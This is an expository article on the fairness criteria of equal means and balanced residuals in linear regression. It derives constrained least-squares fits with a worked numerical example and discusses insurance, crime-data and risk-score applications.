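# Equal means and balanced residuals in linear regression: fairness by constraint or by penalty

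## What do equal means and balanced residuals require?

Equal means and balanced residuals are two fairness conditions for linear regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a number from other numbers. A model meets equal means if its average prediction is the same for two groups of people. It meets balanced residuals if its average error is the same for both groups, so it cannot underpredict on average for one and overpredict for the other. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models Under Demographic Parity Constraint*, list credit scoring, hiring, insurance and health care among the fields that rely on linear models for high-stakes decisions. When past records in such a field differ between two groups, a model fitted to them will usually reproduce much of the difference. Equal means requires the model to remove the difference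 in averages from its predictions, while balanced residuals requires the model to reproduce it exactly.

### Linear regression, residuals and R²

A linear regression predicts an outcome y (a salary, a medical bill, a crime rate) as a weighted sum of features x1, x2 and so on:

ŷ = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + …

The weights β1, β2, … are the coefficients, and the intercept β0 is a constant that sets the overall level. A residual is the recorded outcome minus the prediction, y − ŷ, so a positive residual means that the prediction was too low. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the intercept and coefficients that make the average squared residual as small as possible. Squaring removes the sign of each residual and gives large ones much more weight, so one residual of 10 counts as much as a hundred residuals of 1. Because OLS can choose any intercept, its residuals average exactly zero over all the people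 in the data. OLS does not require them to average zero within each group, as balanced residuals does.

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average squared error to the variance of the outcome. That variance is the average squared error from ignoring the features and predicting the overall average for everyone, so R² is 0 for a model that does no better than this and 1 for a perfect model. Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, interpret R² as the proportion of variance that the model explains. Tierny and colleagues instead compute it as the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the outcomes. The two formulas agree for OLS, but they can differ when a fairness condition moves the coefficients away from the OLS solution, and then only the formula based on squared error still measures accuracy.

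The group indicator, a, is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and p is the share of people in A. A group-aware model includes a as a predictor, and a group-blind model does not.

An invented population makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Groups A and B are equally large, so p = 1/2. Everyone has two features, x1 and x2, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1 inside each group. Group A averages 2 higher on each; say that B averages 0 and A averages 2. The outcome is

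y = 3x1 + x2 + 6a + noise,

where the noise averages zero, has variance 41 and is unrelated to everything else. Members of A thus get 6 points that their features do not account for. Those 6 points might be the trace of past favouritism, or they might reflect something real that x1 and x2 fail to measure. The numbers are identical either way.

The average outcome is 0 in B and 3·2 + 2 + 6 = 14 in A. Within each group, the outcome has variance 9 + 1 + 41 = 51. The difference between the group averages adds p(1 − p)·14² = 49, for a total variance of 100, so each unit of average squared error lowers R² by 0.01. A group-aware OLS fit recovers the coefficients 3, 1 and 6, leaves only the noise unexplained, and has an R² of 0.59.

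### Why deleting the group indicator is not enough

The obvious first attempt at a fair model is to drop a and fit the outcome on x1 and x2 alone. The gap between the groups then shrinks from 14 to 12, not to the 8 one might expect from removing the 6 points from the predictions.

To see why, look at the features over the whole population. Inside each group they are uncorrelated, but both run high in A, so over everyone each has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. Their covariances with the outcome are 10 and 8. OLS solves two equations,

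2β1 + β2 = 10 and β1 + 2β2 = 8,

which give β1 = 4 and β2 = 2. The group-blind fit is 4x1 + 2x2 (plus an intercept of 1), and its R² is 0.56. Each coefficient has gone up by exactly 1 compared with the group-aware fit.

The extra 1 arises because the features partly stand in for the group indicator a. High values of x1 and x2 suggest that a person belongs to A, and the best linear guess of a from the two features puts a weight of 1/6 on each. When a is left out, OLS in effect adds 6 times this guess to the predictions, which raises each coefficient by 6 × 1/6 = 1. The guess is on average 2/3 higher in A than in B, so 4 of the 6 points end up in the predictions and the remaining 2 in the residuals.

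Deleting the indicator does give a member of A and a member of B who both have x1 = x2 = 1 the same prediction, 7. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, calls this the twin test and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. Her counterexample is redlining, the practice by which banks refused loans to residents of selected neighbourhoods. The rule did not formally include race, and neighbours got the same answer whatever their race, yet the excluded neighbourhoods had far more non-white residents than average. Removing the indicator ends what Ogura and Takeda (2020), in *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators*, call direct discrimination, which works through the group indicator, but not indirect discrimination, which works through features that correlate strongly with it.

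The same problem arose in American employment law in the 1970s. Komiyama and Shimao (2017), in *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning*, recall Griggs v. Duke Power Co., in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose hiring decisions did not explicitly depend on race. The company had to stop using test scores and diplomas, which were both highly correlated with race.

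A group-blind fit can also err in opposite directions for two groups. In the example, it underpredicts A by 1 on average and overpredicts B by 1. *Fair quantile regression* (2019) reports the same pattern in simulated data for quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of the outcome instead of its average. When the group indicator was missing, the estimates were too low for one group and too high for the other.

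A modeller who wants to control the difference between groups has to use group membership while fitting, even if the finished model never uses it. Žliobaitė defends this arrangement, which needs group labels in the training data but not at decision time. A model fitted without the labels may be free of discrimination, but only by chance.

### The three gaps and the two criteria

Everything that follows from the two criteria rests on a few differences between averages, always taken as A minus B. The feature gap d is the list of differences between the groups' average features, here (2, 2). The outcome gap D is the difference in average recorded outcome, the prediction gap G the difference in average prediction, and the residual gap R the difference in average residual. An average of differences is the difference of the averages, so

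R = D − G.

For a group-blind model the prediction gap depends only on the feature gap and the coefficients:

G = d'β = d1β1 + d2β2 + …

A group-aware model adds its coefficient on a to that sum. The intercept cancels in both cases because it raises both groups' predictions equally. The averages for the group-blind OLS fit in the example are as follows.

| | Average in A | Average in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
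| Recorded outcome | 14 | 0 | D = 14 |
| Prediction | 13 | 1 | G = 12 |
| Residual | 1 | −1 | R = 2 |

The equal-means criterion is G = 0. The balanced-residuals criterion is R = 0, or equivalently G = D. In the example, a group-blind model has equal means when 2β1 + 2β2 = 0 and balanced residuals when 2β1 + 2β2 = 14. The OLS fit gives 12, so it meets neither criterion but is much closer to balanced residuals.

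The same arithmetic holds in published results. In *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning for Fair Regression*, Zhao and Chen (2020) trained a model on weekly crime figures for 801 Chicago census tracts, under a condition meant to make the ranking of its predictions unrelated to whether a tract was more than 70% Black. The outcome gap in the data, D, was 0.100. The model brought the prediction gap, G, down to −0.010, which left a residual gap of 0.111, equal to D − G up to rounding.

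Equal means is equivalent to zero correlation between predictions and group membership, because the covariance between the group indicator and the prediction is p(1 − p)G, where G is the prediction gap. Komiyama and Shimao point out this equivalence, although they report the gap as an absolute value.

Both criteria are weak. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models*, divide fairness criteria for regression into those that compare expected values and those that compare whole distributions. Equal means is of the first kind. Tierny and colleagues call it weak demographic parity; the strong form requires every group to have the same distribution of predictions. Balanced residuals is also weak, because positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose a model's predictions are off by 20 for every member of A and by 1 for every member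 of B, with half the predictions in each group too high and half too low. The model still has balanced residuals. Ruling this out requires a different condition, such as the one Li and colleagues list as accuracy parity, which can compare the average absolute error in each group.

Papers differ in the sign they give the residual. Žliobaitė, like Zhao and Chen, defines it as outcome minus prediction. Others use prediction minus outcome, as Ogura and Takeda do inside their squared error. Squaring makes the order irrelevant there, and the condition R = 0 is the same under either convention. But a nonzero residual gap changes sign, so the 2 in the example would become −2 and look like overprediction of A. Swapping which group comes first also flips the sign. A reader has to check the order of subtraction and the order of the groups before taking a positive gap to mean that the model underpredicts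 for group A.

### Where the criteria come from

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) introduced both criteria to linear regression in a paper for the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining. They describe it as the first study of linear regression under constraints that control the biasing effect of a given attribute. They derived formulas for the models that minimise squared error under a constraint on either the mean prediction or the residuals. Comparing group means was an older idea. According to Žliobaitė, the difference between group means was the most popular measure in early work on discrimination in data mining, much of which concerned yes-or-no decisions. She credits balanced residuals to Calders and colleagues, and notes that they proposed it as a criterion for a model to meet, not as a measure of how much discrimination there is. A later table of criteria, in Li and colleagues,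 cites a paper from 2019 for equal means and does not list balanced residuals.

Calders and colleagues aimed to correct for two sources of bias in data: gender or racial bias in the collection of social data, and differences between batches. Batch differences are common in laboratories. When technicians process samples in several runs, a new reagent or a recalibrated machine can shift all the readings of one run up or down. The algebra is the same if a stands for the batch instead of the social group, but the moral question is different. Žliobaitė holds that discrimination can occur only where some outcomes are better to receive than others. A low reading does not harm a sample, so an analyst who knows that two batches hold comparable samples can treat the gap between them as an artefact and remove it. With people, whether the gap is an artefact is usually in dispute. Calders and colleagues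 partly addressed this by letting outsiders name features that justify a difference, and then using propensity scores (estimates of how likely someone is to belong to a group, given those features) to compare similar people.

Their experiments covered both aims, with tasks in crime prediction and batch-effect removal, and they report that the methods controlled the attribute's effect in both. Besides the difference in means, they used a rank-based measure, the probability that a random member of one group has a higher value than a random member of the other. A probability of 0.5 means that neither group tends to rank higher.

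The Communities and Crime data set, which covers roughly 2,000 US communities, has become a standard test bed. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists the 2013 paper among the data set's users. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), researchers at La Salle and Rutgers universities assembled the data to develop software for police departments, combining a 1990 survey of law enforcement agencies with crime figures from the FBI's 1995 reports. Each data point is a whole community, and the groups are communities of differing racial make-up. Komiyama and Shimao split the data as the 2013 paper did and got 970 communities with a mean crime rate of 0.35 and 1,024 with a mean of 0.13, a gap of 0.22. Equal means requires a model to predict the same average crime rate for both groups, while balanced residuals requires its average predictions to preserve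 the 0.22 gap.

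## When does each criterion make sense, and can a model meet both?

No model can meet both criteria unless the two groups have the same average outcome. The residual gap R equals the outcome gap D minus the prediction gap G, so a model with equal means (G = 0) has a residual gap of D, which is zero only if D is zero. This holds for any model, linear or not, and for any amount of data. A model that predicts every outcome exactly has balanced residuals, but its average predictions for the two groups differ by the full outcome gap D.

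Each criterion therefore requires a particular value of the prediction gap G. In the invented population, equal means requires G = 0 and balanced residuals requires G = 14, while group-blind OLS gives G = 12.

| Group-blind model | G | R |
|---|---|---|
| Any model with equal means | 0 | 14 |
| 3x1 + x2, plus an intercept | 8 | 6 |
| OLS | 12 | 2 |
| Any model with balanced residuals | 14 | 0 |

G and R always add up to 14, so reducing one gap by a point increases the other by a point. A modeller can also aim for any other value. One natural choice is 8, the gap that remains if predictions follow the true effects of x1 and x2 and ignore the 6 points that the features do not explain. The algebra is equally easy for 0, 8 and 14, but is no basis for choosing among them. Ogura and Takeda object to setting a tolerance on the gap by hand for this reason. The tolerance would have to equal the justified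 part of the difference, and nobody knows how large that part is.

### Group-aware OLS balances its residuals automatically

A model that includes the group indicator needs no fairness condition to reach balanced residuals. At the OLS solution, the derivative of the sum of squared residuals with respect to each coefficient is zero, which gives one equation per predictor, known as the normal equations. Each says that the residuals, multiplied by that predictor and added up, come to zero. Write e for a person's residual. The equations for the intercept and for the group indicator a are

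Σ e = 0 and Σ a·e = 0.

Because a is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, the second sum is the total residual in A. That total is zero, so subtracting it from the first sum leaves a total of zero for B. Both groups then have an average residual of zero, so R = 0. The group-aware fit in the example, 3x1 + x2 + 6a, has a prediction gap of 6 + 2 + 6 = 14, which equals the outcome gap.

For OLS, then, requiring balanced residuals restricts only group-blind models. Their normal equations include one for each feature but none for the group indicator a, so the mean residual can still differ between groups. Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, measure this difference with the covariance between a and the residual, which equals p(1 − p)R.

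Adding the indicator is therefore an easy way to balance the residuals, but a modeller may have good reasons to leave it out. In the example, the group-aware model predicts 6 points more for a member of A than for a member of B with the same features, so it fails the twin test. Zink and Rose, who study payments to health insurers, add that the group variable may be unavailable when the formula is in use, or that paying insurers according to it may encourage too much or too little care.

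### The case for equal means

*Error Parity Fairness* (2022) connects equal means with equal outcome, which concerns the predictions regardless of the true values. It connects balanced residuals with equal opportunity, which concerns the prediction errors. The choice between the two criteria depends largely on whether the recorded outcomes are reliable.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the quality a decision is meant to reward, such as an applicant's potential, from the record used to measure it, such as a test score. Nobody can observe the quality directly, so every fairness method relies on an assumption about it. One assumption, which they call "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of the quality, so a large gap in the records must come from how people were measured or treated. The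 paper cites research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college admissions test, function differently for African-American students and so may not measure their ability properly.

Under this assumption, Friedler and colleagues prove that giving every group a similar distribution of decisions prevents discrimination, which they define as distorting the differences between groups much more than the differences within them. Their theorem requires the whole distributions to be similar, but the equal means criterion makes only the averages equal.

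They also allow a second reading, in which the groups really differ but the decision should ignore the difference. The difference might come from something outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same for both readings, so a person can support equal means without believing that the recorded gap is an error.

Suppose the outcome in the invented population is pay, x1 measures experience, x2 is a manager's rating, and the extra 6 points come from past favouritism towards group A. If experience and ratings are both legitimate grounds for higher pay, the justified gap is 8. A model that predicts 3 + 3x1 + x2 would average 11 for A and 3 for B. Equal means gives both groups an average of 7, which is 4 too low for A and 4 too high for B. Ogura and Takeda call this reverse discrimination.

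But managers who favoured A when setting pay may also have favoured A in their ratings. If the whole rating gap is favouritism, only the 6 points due to experience are justified. If, in addition, A has more experience only because the firm used to hire few members of B, then arguably none of the gap is justified and the target should be 0. Requiring equal means suits this last case but overcorrects in the others, unless the modeller first adjusts for the differences considered justified.

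The crime data raise the same difficulty, and it is harder to resolve there. Recorded crime depends on what residents report and what the police write down, as well as on how much crime there is. Requiring equal means amounts to treating the whole gap of 0.22 between the two groups of communities as an artefact of recording. If much of the gap is real and a city uses the predictions to allocate help for victims, the communities with more crime will get too little help.

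Friedler and colleagues warn that when the groups truly differ in the relevant quality, equalising their decisions gives members of the stronger group worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group receive.

### The case for balanced residuals

The argument for balanced residuals is most concrete in health insurance. Most federally regulated health insurance markets in the United States use a formula that predicts each member's spending and adjusts the insurer's payment to match, so that insurers do not lose money by covering sicker people. If the formula underpredicts spending for a group, insurers lose money on its members. Zink and Rose cite evidence that insurers respond by changing the drugs, services and providers they cover to make their plans less attractive to people in that group.

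Their example is people with mental health or substance use disorders, about 20% of the US population. Suppose these people cost $10,000 a year on average and the formula predicts $8,000. To complete the arithmetic, suppose everyone else costs $5,000 on average, so the overall average is $6,000. OLS residuals average zero over everyone, so if the formula underpredicts by an average of $2,000 for a fifth of the members, it must overpredict by an average of $500 for the rest.

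| | With a disorder | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded spending | $10,000 | $5,000 | D = $5,000 |
| Prediction, OLS | $8,000 | $5,500 | G = $2,500 |
| Prediction, equal means | $6,000 | $6,000 | G = $0 |
| Prediction, balanced residuals | $10,000 | $5,000 | G = $5,000 |

Under equal means, the insurer would lose $4,000 instead of $2,000 on each member with a disorder, and would be overpaid by $1,000 for each of the others. Zink and Rose reject the criterion here because groups like this one often have much higher costs, so similar predictions would be "unfair to both". Balanced residuals removes the average loss on one group and the average profit on the other, so the insurer no longer has that reason to avoid the group as a whole.

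Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, makes a philosophical version of the argument about risk scores, such as the estimated probability that a person will commit another crime. He holds that an algorithm may treat groups differently only in proportion to relevant differences between them. His criterion, base rate tracking, requires the gap between groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted property. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the same requirement as balanced residuals.

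Eva splits the criterion into two requirements. The gap in scores must be no larger than the gap in base rates, and it must be no smaller. Equal means always meets the first requirement but fails the second whenever base rates differ. Eva considers the second at least as compelling as the first. He argues that if women awaiting trial reoffend much less often than men, it would be clearly unfair to predict similar rates for both.

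Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes another way to compare criteria, by what each would require if it held for every possible division of people into groups. Equal means would require the same prediction for everyone, because any two people can each be a group of their own. Balanced residuals would likewise require the same residual for everyone, and since the residuals average zero in a regression with an intercept, every prediction would have to be exactly right. Perfect accuracy is a more attractive ideal than identical predictions, provided that the recorded outcomes are worth predicting perfectly.

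Žliobaitė warns against using the residual gap as a measure of discrimination. A model that fits discriminatory data perfectly has no residuals, and therefore no residual gap, but it repeats all the discrimination. A model that predicts the favoured group's average for everybody treats everybody alike but has a large residual gap. In the pay example, this model would predict 14 for every employee and have a residual gap of 14, the same as any other model with equal means.

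Her objection is decisive if the pay gap is due to favouritism. But in the insurance example, paying insurers the same amount for everyone gives them a reason to avoid people with a disorder. The residual gap is computed the same way in both cases, so a modeller needs outside knowledge about the records to interpret it.

Health spending is not a perfect record of need either. Suppose that people with a disorder go without $2,000 of care they need each year. Their need is $12,000, but a formula with balanced residuals still predicts $10,000 and shows no gap. Zink and Rose acknowledge that their fairness measures assume unbiased outcomes, and that fitting observed spending can reinforce unfair patterns. They mention a different approach, in which researchers moved money towards underpaid groups in the spending data before fitting the formula. This replaces D with a gap that someone has judged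 fair.

### Independence, calibration and the impossibility results

Balanced residuals is the weak form of calibration by group, just as equal means is the weak form of demographic parity (also called independence). A model is calibrated by group if, for every value v, the members of each group who receive a prediction of v have an average outcome of v. Averaging over all values of v makes each group's average outcome equal its average prediction, so both average residuals are zero. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove this step for risk scores in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*.

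The one-line proof therefore also shows that if D is not zero, no model can satisfy the stronger pair of criteria, demographic parity and calibration by group.

A score that tracks the base rates need not be calibrated. Stewart and colleagues give an example with base rates of 2/3 and 1/3. A score of 5/6 for everyone in the first group and 1/2 for everyone in the second is too high by 1/6 in both, so it tracks the base rates but is not calibrated. In OLS, an intercept prevents this uniform error, but it does not prevent errors that cancel within each group.

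The difference matters a good deal for group-blind models. In the invented population, people with x1 = x2 = 1 have an average outcome of 10 if they belong to A and 4 if they belong to B, but a group-blind model must give them all the same prediction. Raising the coefficients until G = 14 balances the average residuals of the two groups, but it cannot make that prediction right for both groups. In a related result, Benger and Ligett proved that full sufficiency may be impossible when the other data do not fully reveal who belongs to which group. Sufficiency means that group membership gives no further information about the outcome once the prediction is known.

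The best-known impossibility result involves another condition, equalised odds. In the version relevant here, the two groups must have the same average score among people who have the predicted property, and also among people who lack it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, showed that a score can satisfy both this condition and calibration by group only if the base rates are equal or the score is perfect. Stewart and colleagues proved that the conflict remains when base rate tracking replaces calibration. Comparing ratios instead of differences does not avoid the conflict either.

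Equalised odds has a place on the same scale as the other two criteria. Let s1 be the average score of people who have the property and s0 the average score of those who lack it, the same in both groups. A group with base rate μ then has an average score of s0 + μ(s1 − s0). Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

G = D(s1 − s0).

For example, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and average scores of s1 = 0.7 and s0 = 0.2, D is 0.2 and G is 0.1, halfway between the two targets. The prediction gap equals D only if s1 − s0 = 1, which requires a perfect score. It is zero only if s1 = s0, when people with and without the property have the same average score. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) uses the same subtraction to show that equalised odds conflicts with demographic parity. A model that predicts perfectly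 therefore meets both equalised odds and balanced residuals, but no improvement in prediction can make balanced residuals compatible with equal means.

COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, shows that a model can pass one related test and fail others. Critics argued in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants because it violated equalised odds. It did satisfy a weak form of calibration, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. That rate need not equal the score, so the weak form does not guarantee balanced residuals. *Reevaluating COMPAS* compared average scores with actual reoffending rates across ethnic groups in four ways and found significant deviations in all four.

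Researchers also disagree about which condition suits which kind of bias. Del Barrio and colleagues recommend demographic parity when the features are distorted but the outcome is sound, and equalised odds when the recorded decision is biased. They consider equalised odds especially suitable where the truth behind past decisions is available. Without that truth, the recommendation is hard to defend, because errors measured against a biased record don't show how far predictions are from the truth. Žliobaitė makes the same objection to the residual gap.

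Philosophers disagree about which of the conditions fairness requires, if any. As Stewart recounts, Hedden argued in 2021 that none of the standard statistical criteria is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration, while Grant defended a version of equalised odds in 2023. If Hedden is right and calibration is necessary, then equal means is not necessary, but balanced residuals is, because calibration implies it.

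## How does an explicit constraint change the least-squares fit?

A constraint limits the coefficients to those that give a chosen prediction gap t. The constrained fit is the one among them with the smallest average squared error. For a group-blind model the prediction gap is d'β, so both criteria take the same form:

d'β = t, with t = 0 for equal means and t = D for balanced residuals.

The formulas of Calders and colleagues come from a standard method that econometricians call restricted or constrained least squares. According to the textbook chapter *Restricted Estimation*, researchers typically impose a constraint because they believe it is true of the coefficients, and they hope to estimate those coefficients more precisely. A modeller who imposes equal means, by contrast, usually knows that the best-fitting coefficients violate the constraint. The algebra still works, but guarantees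 that assume a true constraint do not apply, including Pollock's proof in *Restricted Least-Squares Regression* that the restricted estimates are unbiased.

### Deriving the constrained coefficients

Let S be the covariance matrix of the features over everyone, and let c be the list of covariances between each feature and the outcome. The intercept cancels out of the gap, so the model can still use whichever intercept makes the residuals average zero. With that intercept, the average squared error is

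variance of y − 2c'β + β'Sβ.

Without a constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives Sβ = c. In the invented population, this is the pair of equations from the first section, 2β1 + β2 = 10 and β1 + 2β2 = 8.

The constraint lets the coefficients move only in directions that keep d'β equal to t. At the best point, no such move reduces the error, so the error can slope only in the direction of d. The Lagrange multiplier k is the unknown size of that slope. The derivation has five steps.

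1. Add 2k(d'β − t) to the average squared error. The added term is zero whenever the constraint holds, and the 2 only simplifies the next line.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero. This gives Sβ = c − kd.
3. Multiply by the inverse of S. Since S^-1 c is the OLS solution, β = β_OLS − k S^-1 d.
4. Multiply by d' and require a gap of t. Writing q for d'S^-1 d, this gives t = d'β_OLS − kq, so k = (d'β_OLS − t)/q.
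5. Put this value of k back into step 3:

β = β_OLS − S^-1 d (d'β_OLS − t)/q.

The online chapter *Constrained Least Squares* describes the constrained fit as the OLS fit minus a correction proportional to how far OLS violates the restriction. If OLS already gives a gap of t, k is zero and the coefficients do not change.

Du, Wu and Tong (2021) follow the same steps for equal means in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*. They subtract the groups in the opposite order, but d appears twice in the correction, so the sign cancels.

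The correction to the coefficients is a multiple of S^-1 d. The best linear predictor of membership in A from the features has coefficients p(1 − p)S^-1 d, or 1/6 each in the example, so it is also a multiple of S^-1 d. A constraint on the gap therefore adds or subtracts a multiple of this predictor.

Decision trees have a similar correction. A regression tree sorts people into "leaves" and predicts the average outcome in each leaf. *A General Framework for Fair Regression* (Fitzsimons, Al Ali and colleagues, 2018) imposes equal means on a trained tree by adjusting each leaf's prediction. The adjustment is proportional to the difference between the shares of group A and group B that land in the leaf, so a leaf that receives the same share of each group keeps its prediction.

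### The two fits in the example

Over everyone, each feature has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The feature gap is d = (2, 2), so S^-1 d = (2/3, 2/3) and q = 2 × 2/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 8/3. The OLS coefficients are 4 and 2, so the gap in mean predictions is 4 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 12.

For equal means, k = 12/(8/3) = 4.5, so each coefficient falls by 4.5 × 2/3 = 3, and the model becomes 7 + x1 − x2. Its average prediction is 7 + 2 − 2 = 7 for A and 7 for B, so the gap is 0, as required.

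For balanced residuals, k = (12 − 14)/(8/3) = −0.75, so each coefficient rises by 0.5. The new coefficients are (4.5, 2.5), and the intercept is zero. The average prediction is 9 + 5 = 14 for group A and 0 for group B. These match the recorded averages, so the residuals average zero in both groups.

Substitution gives the same answer without a multiplier. The equal-means constraint requires 2β1 + 2β2 = 0, so β2 = −β1, and the model becomes an intercept plus β1(x1 − x2). This is an ordinary regression on one feature, x1 − x2. Its covariance with the outcome is 10 − 8 = 2 and its variance is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so the slope β1 is 2/2 = 1.

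*Constrained Least Squares* compares the two methods on academic salary data. OLS gives a coefficient of 535 on years since the PhD and −477 on years of service. With the two coefficients constrained to be equal, both methods estimate each coefficient as −6.376.

### The smallest rise in error for any gap

Moving the coefficients away from their OLS values by Δ raises the average squared error by Δ'SΔ. Greene proves this in *Econometrics I* in terms of sums of squares, where the cross term vanishes because OLS residuals are uncorrelated with every feature.

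The constrained fit changes the coefficients by −kS^-1 d, so the rise is k²d'S^-1 d = k²q. Replacing k with (G_OLS − G)/q gives

smallest rise in average squared error = (G − G_OLS)²/q.

The constrained fit raises the error by 54. Other coefficients can also make the means equal, but they raise the error more. Leaving β1 at 4 and cutting β2 to −4 raises it by 72, and predicting 7 for everyone raises it by 56. In this population, the best group-blind model with equal means is therefore barely more accurate than a constant.

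| Target gap | β1, β2 | Rise in average squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (OLS) | 4, 2 | 0 | 44 |
| 14 (balanced residuals) | 4.5, 2.5 | 1.5 | 45.5 |
| 8 (gap due to the true effects of x1 and x2) | 3, 1 | 6 | 50 |
| 0 (equal means) | 1, −1 | 54 | 98 |

The modeller chooses only the target gap, which determines the coefficients and the error however many features there are. The increase in squared error over OLS is proportional to the square of the distance between the target gap and the OLS gap. Equal means moves the gap 12 points from its OLS value and balanced residuals moves it 2, so equal means adds 36 times as much squared error.

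The other quantity in the formula, q, measures how easily changing the coefficients changes the gap. If the groups' average features barely differ, q is close to zero and even a one-point change in the gap greatly increases the squared error. If the averages are equal, every group-blind linear model has a gap of zero, so equal means holds with no increase in error. Balanced residuals is then impossible unless D is also zero.

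The formula also requires S to have an inverse, which it lacks if one feature duplicates another. Pollock points out that a restriction can sometimes supply the missing information and make the solution unique anyway. A restriction on the prediction gap cannot do this, because it is built from averages of the same data. If two features are identical, their entries in d are identical too, so the constraint does not determine how to divide the weight between them, and the modeller has to drop one.

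### Where the extra error falls

OLS residuals have zero covariance with every feature. Under a constraint, the covariance between feature j and the residual becomes k times d_j, where d_j is that feature's entry in the feature gap (step 2 of the derivation). In the example, the equal-means constraint makes this covariance 4.5 × 2 = 9 for both features. In either group, the model therefore underpredicts for people with high values of x1 or x2 and overpredicts for people with low values.

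This matters when the features themselves mark groups of people. *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression* (van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues, 2016) studies the formula that pays Dutch health insurers. The formula's predictors are mostly yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a person has a certain class of diagnosis. OLS balances the residuals for each of these indicators, as it does for a group indicator. But the formula underpaid insurers by about 1,200 euros a year for each person who had used home care in the previous year. The Dutch health minister considered it inappropriate to fix this by adding home-care use as a predictor, because that would give a strong incentive to overuse home care.

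A constraint can reduce the underpayment without the extra predictor. It raises payments for diagnoses that are common among users of home care and, because the total is fixed, lowers payments for people without those diagnoses. Payments then no longer match spending for the diagnosis groups. As van Kleef and colleagues stress, the constraint reduces mispayment for some groups and increases it for others, so someone has to decide which groups matter most.

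### Tolerance bands and one-sided limits

Many rules allow some leeway. A tolerance band requires the gap to lie within a stated distance of the target, for example between −3 and 3 for equal means. Since the smallest possible error rises with the distance from the OLS gap, the solution takes two steps:

- If the OLS gap lies inside the band, keep the OLS fit.
- If it lies outside, use the nearest edge of the band as t in the formula.

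In the example, the OLS gap of 12 lies outside the band from −3 to 3, so t = 3. The coefficients become 1.75 and −0.25, and the error rises by 81/(8/3), about 30, instead of the 54 under exact equality. Each further reduction in the target gap adds more error than the last. Lowering it from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.4, while lowering it from 1 to 0 adds 8.6.

The same tolerance of 3 has no effect when applied to balanced residuals. The OLS residual gap is 2, which is already within the tolerance, and OLS has the smallest error of all linear fits to these features. A firm could therefore adopt the rule and announce that it complies without changing its model. *Constrained Least Squares* gives a similar example with the salary data. Requiring the coefficient on academic discipline to be at least zero changes nothing, because OLS already puts it at 14,505. Requiring it to be at most zero sets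 it to zero and changes the other coefficients.

A relative tolerance avoids this problem. Zink and Rose limit the covariance between group membership and the residual to a fraction m of its value under OLS, so any m below 1 changes the fit unless that value is already zero. A related method, from earlier work by van Kleef and colleagues, sets the group's average prediction to a weighted average of its recorded spending and its OLS prediction, with weight α on the OLS prediction. An α of 0.5 removes half of the group's average residual. The added error grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so removing half of the gap adds only a quarter as much error as removing all of it. In the example, lowering the residual gap from 2 to 1 raises the error by 0.375, compared with 1.5 for full balance. Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar (2020) found on Dutch data that lighter constraints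 can lead to better outcomes than OLS (*Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression*).

A one-sided limit restricts the gap in only one direction. Zink and Rose use one because they are concerned about underpayment and because it speeds up computation. When OLS underpredicts for the group, dropping the other limit doesn't change the solution, because the best constrained fit has the allowed gap closest to the OLS gap.

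The order of subtraction matters much more with a one-sided limit. Du and colleagues allow a relaxed rule that caps the signed mean difference at τ. In the example, the rule "A minus B at most 3" lowers the gap from 12 to 3. If the modeller subtracts A from B instead, the OLS difference is −12, which already satisfies the rule, so the full gap remains. Limiting the absolute value of the gap prevents this mistake.

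### Three equivalent constraints on the residuals

The balanced-residuals constraint appears in the literature in at least three forms: the groups have equal average residuals, one group has an average residual of zero, or the covariance between group membership and the residual is zero. With a free intercept, all three give the same model.

Let r_A and r_B be the average residuals in the two groups. The intercept makes the residuals average zero over everyone, so p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B = 0. The residual gap is R = r_A − r_B. Solving the two equations gives

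r_A = (1 − p)R and r_B = −pR.

To find the covariance, we subtract p from the group indicator, multiply by the residual and average. Members of A contribute p(1 − p)r_A and members of B contribute −p(1 − p)r_B, for a total of p(1 − p)R. Each of the three quantities is a fixed multiple of R, so if one is zero, the others are too.

In the earlier insurance example, p = 0.2 and the average residuals are $2,000 and −$500, so the residual gap is $2,500 and the covariance is 0.16 × 2,500 = 400. A constraint that sets any one of these four quantities to zero sets them all to zero.

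A tolerance needs more care, because the same number allows a different residual gap on each of the three scales. A limit of 100 allows a gap of $125 when it applies to the average residual of people with a disorder, and $625 when it applies to the covariance. A fraction of the OLS value allows the same gap on all three scales, so Zink and Rose's m and the weight α give the same coefficients when m = α and OLS underpredicts for the group.

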